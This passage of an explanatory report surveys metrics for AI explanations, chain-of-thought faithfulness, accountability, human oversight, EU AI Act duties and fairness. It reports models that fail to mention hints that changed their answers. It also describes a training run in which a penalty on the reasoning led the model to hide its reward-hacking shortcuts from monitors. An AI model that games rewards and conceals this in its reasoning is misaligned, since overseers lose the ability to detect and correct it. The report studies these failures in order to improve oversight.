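The templates describe models, not the whole systems that contain them. A hospital that read a document about a model would not learn, for example, that other software in the product shrinks each scan before the model receives it. NIST argued that system documentation was harder to standardise because researchers had studied it less thoroughly. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls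 for stronger system-level guidance*. The templates also describe a model in general, whereas event logs record what a system did in a particular case.

A buyer could turn the templates into a metric by calculating the share of recommended fields that a supplier has filled in. This metric would have the same weakness as the index, because vague or false entries would still count. NIST also points out that disclosure carries risks. Evaluation results that help a buyer judge whether a model is suitable may also help an attacker, and details about data can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, so more disclosure is not always better.

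### Whether an explanation matches the model

SHAP, LIME and similar tools explain an output by giving each input feature a weight for how much it mattered. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed testing them by changing the input and comparing the effect that the weights imply with the effect on the model's output. Their metric, infidelity, is the expected squared gap between the two:

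infidelity = average of (I · Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here x is the input, f is the model, I is the change that the tester subtracts from the input, and Φ is the list of weights. The term I · Φ multiplies each feature's change by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income, savings and a rating of their neighbourhood, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its formula is 40 × income + 20 × savings, which ignores the neighbourhood. One applicant has the maximum on all three features and scores 60. An explanation tool assigns a weight of 40 to income, 5 to savings and 15 to the neighbourhood. The tester then sets each feature to zero, one at a time.

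| Feature set to zero | Actual fall in score | Fall implied by the weights | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Savings | 20 | 5 | 225 |
| Neighbourhood | 0 | 15 | 225 |

Infidelity is the average of the last column, 450 / 3 = 150. A perfect explanation would have an infidelity of zero.

The result depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester always sets all three features to zero together, the score falls by 60, as the weights imply, and the same misleading explanation gets a perfect result. For images, Yeh and colleagues removed square patches, because removing single pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. Two suppliers' infidelity figures are comparable only if both used the same changes and the same scale for the model's output.

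When testers know which features a model uses, they can use a simpler metric called recall, which is the share of those features that appear near the top of the explanation. The lender's model uses income and savings, but the explanation's two largest weights are for income and the neighbourhood, so recall is 50%. The applicant would believe that moving house might help. However, testers rarely know which features a large model uses. They can test the explanation tool on a small model with a known formula, but then they have to assume that the tool works equally well on the large one.

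Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input barely changes. Yeh and colleagues use the largest such change within a small distance r of the original input:

max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ for any input y within r of x

If an almost identical applicant got weights of 40, 15 and 5, the distance between the two explanations would be √(0² + 10² + 10²) ≈ 14. Low sensitivity is desirable because such a difference would give two people with nearly the same finances different ideas of what to improve. But a tool can achieve zero sensitivity by giving everyone the same explanation. If it assigned 20 to each feature for every applicant, its infidelity would rise to about 267. Sensitivity is therefore useful only alongside infidelity. Averaging the explanations of many similar inputs lowered both in most of the cases that Yeh and colleagues tried.

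### Sanity checks for heat maps

Saliency maps are heat maps meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model. Researchers had often judged them by whether they looked reasonable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that any saliency method should pass.

One test replaces what the model has learned with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer starting from the output. This makes the model useless, so a map that explains it should look very different. The other test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new model on them. The new model can memorise the shuffled labels, but it learns nothing about how images relate to their true labels. If the map of a medical scan looks the same after the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain the link between the scan and the diagnosis.

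Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the model the researchers randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture and has no access to the model. They had seemed convincing because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline. GradCAM passed, as did plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output.

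Tests of other methods showed that visual judgement is unreliable. With integrated gradients, a person could still make out the bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. But the method also gives each pixel a positive or negative sign, depending on whether it counted for or against the answer. When the comparison included these signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

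A later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that results of the randomisation test depend on the images and the task. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary backpropagation both passed the modified tests, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either. A failure therefore counts against a method only for a particular kind of task. Passing is weak evidence too, because a method that drew a random map every time would also pass, since its maps would change whenever the model did. The tests are best for rejecting methods before anyone pays for a user study.

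### Whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be of no help to the person reading it. Researchers often test this by asking people to predict the model's output. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will do. In counterfactual simulation, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses to compare types of explanation, they see the input, the output and the explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. The lender's applicant, for example, might have to predict the score with half the savings. A useful metric is the gain in accuracy:

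simulation gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The comparison without an explanation is essential, since people can often guess what a model will do from common sense.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reports four experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. For some people the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

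In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. They did not follow it more closely, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments, on average, by copying the model. They did report more confidence in their model than people with the hidden eight-feature model reported in theirs, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

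The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median.

The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it returned for people who saw no warning, but the groups did not differ significantly when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The experiments used one simple kind of model and members of the public, so radiologists might behave differently. Still, of the two things the researchers measured that "interpretability" is supposed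 to improve, one got better and the other got worse. A hospital that buys heat maps to catch errors should test radiologists on scans that include some the system gets wrong, and compare how often they overrule the wrong answers with and without the maps. It should also count how often they overrule correct answers.

Newer work suggests that metrics such as infidelity are a poor substitute for testing people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an online study using artificial heat maps whose correctness the researchers could control. A moderate loss of correctness made people worse at predicting the model's output, but further losses changed little, and even fully correct maps did not ensure accurate predictions. People can also predict well without understanding the model, for instance by learning that a certain shape under the highlighted area goes with a certain label.

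User studies are expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well both people and language models predicted a model's answers before and after seeing its explanations for its own answers. A language model used as a stand-in can ignore the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns. If a question asks for the capital of France, the stand-in can predict the other model's answer by answering the question itself. Researchers can detect this by swapping in explanations from unrelated questions. If the stand-in's accuracy doesn't fall, it was not using the explanations.

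### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation, but it may omit what actually determined the answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question once without the hint and again with it, for example with a remark that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably affected it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint:

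acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

An earlier study of this kind by Anthropic researchers found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% for hints about what the user wanted to hear.

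The rate also depends on the grading method and what counts as acknowledgement. When Young applied three grading methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. Some answers may also have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, in which case there was nothing to acknowledge.

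The result of a transparency test depends on which text the tester reads. A keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in the models' reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. A claimant who sees only the chatbot's answer would miss most of the admissions, so an agency auditing the chatbot should insist on access to its reasoning as well.

Planted hints are artificial, and some researchers instead edit the model's reasoning, cutting it short or inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably didn't produce it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion to Young's study, cites work that examined models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning.

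A model's written reasoning can help a monitor catch misconduct even when its acknowledgement rate is low, but it could become less informative as designs change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. A hint test can still show whether the text mentions an influence, but the model would do less of its computation through the text.

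### What happened when training penalised open reasoning

Training can put pressure on a model's written reasoning, as happened in a small Google training run that was not part of any product. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, to the model's reasoning as well as its work. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

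| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Counting suspicious words would have shown a large improvement during the run, while the model's conduct got worse. If shortcuts increased in line with the features associated with them, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the exact figures from one small run may not carry over to larger models.

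The episode is a case of Goodhart's law in which the metric stopped working and the developer also lost some of the evidence needed to notice the failure. Some models may be especially prone to this. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist.

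Training a model to raise its acknowledgement rate could fail in a different way, because the model might learn to list every hint in the question, whether or not the hint affected its answer. Its rate would approach 100%, but readers still would not know what determined the answer. Testers could catch this by also counting how often the model claims that a hint influenced it when its answer did not change. It is safer to keep transparency metrics out of training and to check for shortcuts by examining the finished work.

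## Measuring accountability and human control

When a check of an agent's finished work finds a shortcut, someone still has to correct the mistake, repair any harm and answer for it. Accountability depends on those people and the records they keep, so testers cannot measure it by running the model alone. Suppose two benefits agencies use the same chatbot with the same settings. Any benchmark would give both chatbots the same score, even if only one agency keeps logs, has a named official who can correct wrong advice, and compensates claimants who lost money because of it.

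Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, describe accountability as answerability: people have to justify their actions to an authority that can impose consequences. They warn that companies can avoid this by blaming the computer, and that responsibility becomes harder to assign when many companies contribute to one system. In practice, accountability has five parts:

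- A named person is responsible for the system and has the authority to change or stop it.
- Records allow a reviewer to reconstruct what the system did and why.
- Staff detect failures and correct them.
- Outsiders, such as auditors or regulators, can check the records and the system.
- People harmed by a decision can get it reversed or receive compensation.

NIST's catalogue has almost nothing on any of these. Even the first part takes more evidence than it may seem to. An article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It calls instead for a named reviewer, that person's decision-making authority, the events that should trigger an intervention, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

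### The CSIRO catalogue

Xia and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, drew 11 "process metrics" from a review of 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, such as government frameworks. Each group of processes also has resource metrics, for the laws, guidelines and tools that staff need, and product metrics, for the documents and system features that should result.

| Group | Process metrics | Examples of resources | Examples of products |
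|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Defined roles; a governance committee; a stated tolerance for risk; staff training; assessment of skills | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Position descriptions; training certificates |
| Auditability | Records of data; records of models; system records and logs; audits | Templates for documenting data and models | Logs; audit reports |
| Redress | Incident reporting and response; built-in redundancy | Incident-management software | Incident records; a way for users to report errors |

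According to the catalogue, logs should cover what users typed and how the system responded, any incidents and the steps staff took to resolve them, and changes to the system's configuration. Audits should take place before release, after release and after incidents, and the organisation should have a set procedure for acting on the findings.

Most of the metrics are yes-or-no questions, so a company whose governance committee has never met could get the same answer as one whose committee has blocked a dangerous product. Xia and colleagues acknowledged this and wanted later versions to score how well each process works. Only two of the 11 process metrics cover redress. One of those is redundancy, meaning backup components that keep a system running, which does little for a claimant who has lost a payment.

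There is little evidence that the catalogue works in practice. In 2023, Xia and colleagues wrote that user testing to validate it was still under way, and they reported no results. Until someone shows that organisations with more "yes" answers handle failures better, the catalogue is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a measure of accountability.

### Turning records into numbers

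An evaluator who wants numbers could start with four measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction rate | Consequential actions that a reviewer can reconstruct from the records / all consequential actions |
| Detection time | Time from a failure until a person or monitoring program notices it |
| Stop time | Time from the decision to stop a system until its last action takes effect |
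| Audit closure rate | Audit findings that the auditor confirms as fixed / all findings |

The ideas behind these measures come from existing proposals and laws. The CSIRO catalogue calls for logs and for improvements after audits. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted agencies to monitor systems as they run, to catch and fix critical flaws in time. The EU AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems. Because the formulas don't come from these sources, the four measures are only candidates, and someone would have to validate them before a regulator set thresholds.

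The reconstruction rate counts only consequential actions because a nearly complete log can still omit most of them. Suppose an airline's agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and the log contains 970 of them. Twenty of the actions were refunds or cancellations, and the rest were routine steps such as looking up a booking. The 30 missing actions include 12 of the 20 refunds and cancellations, perhaps because refunds go through a payment company whose records the airline never connected to its own.

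completeness overall = 970 / 1,000 = 97%

completeness for consequential actions = 8 / 20 = 40%

To find the 12 actions missing from the log, the airline would have to compare the log with an independent record, such as its bank statements. It should also decide in advance which actions are consequential. Otherwise, it could improve its score by calling the 12 unlogged actions inconsequential.

Even a logged action may be impossible to reconstruct. If two of the eight entries give the amount of a refund but not what the customer asked for, a reviewer cannot tell why the agent paid it, and the reconstruction rate is 6 / 20, or 30%. An auditor could test this by picking ten refunds from the bank statements and asking staff who had not handled them to explain each one from the records. If the staff could explain all ten but the airline had made thousands of refunds, the true rate could still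 plausibly be as low as 74%. More logging can also introduce security weaknesses, as the 2021 commission pointed out about new monitoring equipment.

Average detection time leaves out failures that nobody notices, so an agency with poor monitoring could report an excellent figure. The choice of average also matters. If an agency finds five failures after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 90 days, the median is two days and the mean is almost 20, but the 90-day failure may have done most of the harm. The agency should therefore report the longest time as well. It could also plant harmless failures, such as an outdated benefit rate in a test account, and count how many its staff notice.

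Stop time should include everything that happens after someone decides to stop the system, because an agent may already have sent instructions to other software. If an agent issues 30 refunds a minute and takes 15 minutes to stop, it will issue another 450 before it stops. Testers should run stop drills on nights and weekends too. The slowest result is more informative than the average. A fast stop can also do damage, for instance by leaving a customer with a cancelled booking and no refund, so testers should use a working copy of the system and check what state it was in when it stopped.

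An audit closure rate doesn't account for the severity of findings. A company that has fixed 18 of 20 findings has a rate of 90%, whether the two still open are spelling mistakes in its manual or include the lack of an appeals procedure. A company can also raise its rate by hiring a lenient auditor. Readers need a list of the serious findings that remain open and how long each has been open.

None of the four measures covers redress. Suppose an audit finds that 100 claimants lost money because of wrong advice. Of these, 25 complained, and the agency compensated 20 of them. It can report that it compensated 80% of those who complained, but it compensated only 20% of those it harmed. The second figure is the better measure of redress, though it requires the agency to look for people who never complained.

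### Testing whether people notice errors

Many organisations rely on a person to check an AI system's outputs. This gives them control over the system only if that person notices and corrects errors and mostly leaves correct outputs alone. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect problems, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions accurately.

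For example, a benefits agency might ask an official to review 200 recommended decisions, 20 of which the testers know to be wrong.

| What the official did | Count | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a wrong recommendation | 12 of 20 | Error-detection rate: 60% |
| Replaced a wrong recommendation with the right decision | 9 of 20 | Correction rate: 45% |
| Overturned a correct recommendation | 18 of 180 | False-override rate: 10% |

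Without the official, 20 of the 200 decisions would have been wrong. With the official, 29 are wrong, including 11 of those 20 and 18 that the official should have left alone. The oversight made the decisions worse, but the detection rate of 60% on its own would have made it look useful, and an official who rejected every recommendation would have a detection rate of 100%.

These rates don't show why the official missed errors. The cases may have been hard, or the official may have relied too much on the system, which researchers call automation bias. To separate the two, testers can give the same cases to similar officials who do not see the recommendations. If those officials get 16 of the 20 cases right, and officials who see the wrong recommendations get 9 right, over-reliance accounts for the 35-percentage-point difference. Testers should make the same comparison for the 180 correct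 recommendations, because the system may help officials more on those cases than it hurts them on the other 20.

Langer and colleagues also propose experiments that compare designs for oversight, such as different kinds of explanation. The New York apartment study was an experiment of this kind, and it found that seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its price for the unusual apartment. An agency should therefore test whether an explanation feature helps its own staff before counting it as a safeguard.

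A test can easily make overseers look better than they are. People who know they are being tested pay more attention, and errors are easier to find when one case in ten is wrong than when one in a hundred is. A more realistic test would plant errors in the official's ordinary work, at about the usual rate, and intercept them before any decision reached a claimant. At one error per hundred cases, though, a test with 20 errors would require 2,000 cases. The agency should also repeat the test after a major upgrade, even one that makes the system more accurate, because people who trust a system more are less likely to notice when it fails.

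Testers can use planted errors only where they know the right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so testers may not know whether an official was right to overturn a decision as unfair. Results from one job also may not apply to another. Supervising an autonomous vehicle requires staying alert for long periods, while reviewing a hiring system may require training in ethical reasoning.

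### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging, oversight and incident reporting for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have one developed and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work.

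| Duty | Main requirement | Numbers in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control | At least six months |
| Human oversight | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification, with some exceptions |
| Incident reporting | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, and 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

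The Act sets retention periods, deadlines and a minimum number of people, but no minimum for the share of events logged, the share of errors that overseers catch or the speed at which a system can be stopped. A company could meet every numerical requirement in the table with a log as incomplete as the airline's.

The logging duty in *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match. They need not include inputs that produced no match, so an auditor might be unable to investigate cases where the system failed to recognise someone.

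*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months may be too short for a benefits agency, since a claimant might discover an underpayment a year later. The agency could choose a better period by checking how long after a decision its complaints usually arrive.

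*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that overseers can, among other things, remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An official who is aware of this bias can still miss eight of 20 wrong recommendations. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act does not define how much is enough. The rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match does not guarantee that they will catch errors either. If each reviewer missed 40% of false matches independently, both would miss 16%. The true figure could be much higher, because a false match that closely resembles the suspect is likely to fool both reviewers.

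The reporting deadlines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that took 90 days to notice a serious failure could report it 105 days after it happened and still be on time. A regulator who tracked only whether reports were on time would miss that delay, and should also ask how long detection took. Once a provider has reported an incident, it must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, which protects the evidence that outside scrutiny depends on.

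### When the duties apply

The logging and oversight duties were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. A system that decides benefit claims would probably have to comply from the 2027 date, and the hospital's scan reader from the 2028 date.

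The start date for incident reporting is less clear. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the same two later dates as for logging and oversight. The Omnibus does not list Article 73 among the provisions it postponed. However, the central bank's reading is more convincing in practice, because the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

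If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so the benefits agency would eventually have to meet the requirements, but a private company with an old hiring system might never have to.

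The Omnibus also made common metrics somewhat less likely. The original Act gave the European Commission the power to impose a standard template for providers' plans for monitoring systems after release. The Commission will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, which gives providers more flexibility but makes their results harder to compare. Under another change, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

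### The paperwork problem

Critics argue that process metrics reward paperwork. Langer and colleagues say a checklist for human oversight might include whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. A company could tick both boxes after giving the overseer a one-hour course and without ever pressing the button. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible.

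The main reply is that testing results is expensive, and impossible without records. Studies of overseers require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and an organisation might have to repeat them whenever the software or staff changes. Small businesses may not be able to afford this. An auditor also cannot calculate a reconstruction rate for an agency that keeps no logs. Xia and colleagues defend a focus on process by arguing that fair and thorough procedures make independent audits possible.

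Checklists are an easy way to find missing safeguards but weak evidence that existing ones are effective. A company that says it has no logs or no way to stop its agent clearly has a problem, but if it says it has both, an evaluator still knows little about whether they work.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by testing overseers when a checklist gives unclear results. But a company with flawless paperwork and inattentive overseers would then escape testing. A regulator could instead choose some high-risk systems at random each year, regardless of their paperwork, and ask each company to run a stop drill and explain ten past decisions from its records.

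## Measuring fairness and political neutrality

A company's records can explain individual decisions without showing whether its system treats groups of people equally. Fairness, unlike accountability, has exact metrics, but some of them conflict, so a system that passes one may be bound to fail another. Since 2025, the US government has required the language models it buys to be politically neutral, but political neutrality has no agreed definition and several competing tests.

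### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose the benefits agency uses software to mark claims that probably contain an error. Staff investigate every marked claim, and payment stops until they finish. The agency wants to know whether the software treats claimants under 30 and older claimants fairly.

NIST's catalogue has formulas for four common definitions of fairness. In these, A is the claimant's group (0 or 1), Ŷ is the software's decision (1 if it marks the claim), Y is the truth (1 if the claim contains an error), and S is a risk score, if the software produces one. P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) is the share of group 0 whose claims the software marks.

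- Demographic parity: the software marks the same share of each group, so P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1). Under the four-fifths threshold, the lower rate must be at least 0.8 times the higher one.
- Equal opportunity: among claims that do contain an error, the software marks the same share in each group, so P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1).
- Equalised odds: the software also marks the same share of correct claims in each group, so P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=1) for both y=1 and y=0.
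- Calibration within groups: claims with the same score are equally likely to contain an error in each group, so P(Y=1 | S=s, A=0) = P(Y=1 | S=s, A=1) for every score s.

When software only answers yes or no, testers often check predictive parity, a narrower version of calibration. It requires marked claims from each group to be equally likely to contain an error. That likelihood is the software's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV).

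In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 claims from each group, half of the younger claimants' claims contain an error, compared with a fifth of the older claimants', perhaps because many younger claimants have irregular pay.

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Claims with an error that the software marks | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
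| Correct claims that the software marks | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| All claims that the software marks | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Marked claims that contain an error | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

The vendor could truthfully advertise perfect equal opportunity and predictive parity. But the software fails equalised odds, because a younger claimant who has done nothing wrong is four times as likely as an equally innocent older one to lose payments during an investigation. It also fails demographic parity, with a ratio of 20/50, or 0.4.

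Another weakness of the four-fifths threshold is that the ratio depends on which outcome the tester counts. If software marked 10% of one group's claims and 5% of another's, the ratio would be 0.5 for marked claims but about 0.95 (90/95) for unmarked ones, so the same decisions would fail or pass depending on how the vendor phrased the result.

### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group's claims that contain an error. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of erroneous claims that the software misses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct claims that it marks.

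In a group with N claims, the software correctly marks (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. For every correct mark it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong marks by the number of correct claims, (1 − p) × N, gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, so only the first term differs:

under 30: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%

30 and over: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5%

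If the base rates differ, the agency can't equalise PPV, FNR and FPR at once, unless the software never marks a correct claim or never finds an error. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2016 in work on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the same year, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores. If a score is calibrated within each group, its average for actual positives and its average for actual negatives can't both match across groups, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

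One reply is to choose the metric according to the harm each error causes. When the agency wrongly flags people, it stops payments to people who made no mistake, so it has good reason to equalise false-positive rates. A hospital would probably worry more about missing a tumour than about rechecking a healthy scan, so it should give priority to equal false-negative rates.

Closing the gap in false-positive rates can make the software less accurate, though. If the agency lowered the younger group's rate to 5% and kept PPV at 80%, the software could mark only 125 of that group's claims and would miss 400 of the 500 errors. The agency could also satisfy equalised odds by marking 160 correct claims from older people instead of 40, which would help nobody. It should therefore publish each group's rates as well as the gap between them.

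Another option is to relax one condition. Suppose the agency accepts a PPV of 85% for younger claimants and 75% for older ones, with the same FNR as before. The false-positive rates become about 14% and 7%, which halves the gap. The agency could also reduce the harm by continuing payments during investigations. The fairness metrics would all stay the same, but a wrong mark would do a claimant much less harm.

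These calculations all assume that the agency knows which claims contain errors. If staff have always investigated younger people more thoroughly, they will have found more of that group's errors, and its recorded base rate will be too high. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it uses only the software's decisions. But perfect software would fail this test, because it would mark 50% of the younger group's claims and 20% of the older group's.

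### Fairness tests for language models

The agency's chatbot is harder to assess because its written answers often contain no decision that a tester could enter as Ŷ. Researchers have mostly relied on stereotype benchmarks and counterfactual prompts.

CrowS-Pairs, one of the stereotype benchmarks in NIST's catalogue, uses pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and 50% is ideal. A model that chose at random would score about 50%, but so would one that strongly favored the more stereotypical sentence in half of the pairs and the less stereotypical one in the rest.

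Counterfactual prompts are closer to ordinary use. The tester keeps the task the same and changes the demographic group, language or dialect. For example, the agency could send its chatbot 200 benefits questions twice, changing only the claimant's name. Suppose 20 questions get a correct answer only with the first name and another 20 only with the second. Accuracy is the same for both names, but 40 results changed. To find out whether the names caused the changes, the agency would have to repeat the questions with the same name. If about 40 results still change, the chatbot is inconsistent but probably not biased.

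There is little evidence that stereotype scores predict unfair results in use, and some evidence that they don't. In 2024, Kristian Lum and colleagues compared standard tests of gender bias with tests based on more realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories. The two sets of scores were not significantly correlated, and the model that looked least biased on the standard tests was no more likely than chance to look least biased on the realistic ones. Even the realistic tests measured only the text, not its effect on people. An agency that wants to know whether its chatbot disadvantages a group should also compare how often members of each group lose benefits after following its advice.

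### The US neutrality requirement

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion; quoted in Harper). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

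The Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into purchasing rules in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum covers new contracts for language models, except in national security systems, and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
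- a document summarising the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

A vendor could supply all four without testing for political bias. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, system prompts and content filters, and can request the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations, such as tests with pairs of political prompts, or scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. OMB names no benchmark and sets no passing score. It had some reason to be flexible, since a reseller may know little about how a developer trained a model, and neutrality hardly matters in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. But Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

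Agencies have since written different versions of the requirement. The table draws on the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), Harper's report on the Pentagon, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the government.

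| Buyer | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Default answers must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint | The contractor tests for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and checks compliance again every year |
| Pentagon | The model must comply with the order's two principles | The contractor supplies documents, and each part of the department can adapt the wording to its purchase |
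| GSA | The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively | The government can run its own automated assessments, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |

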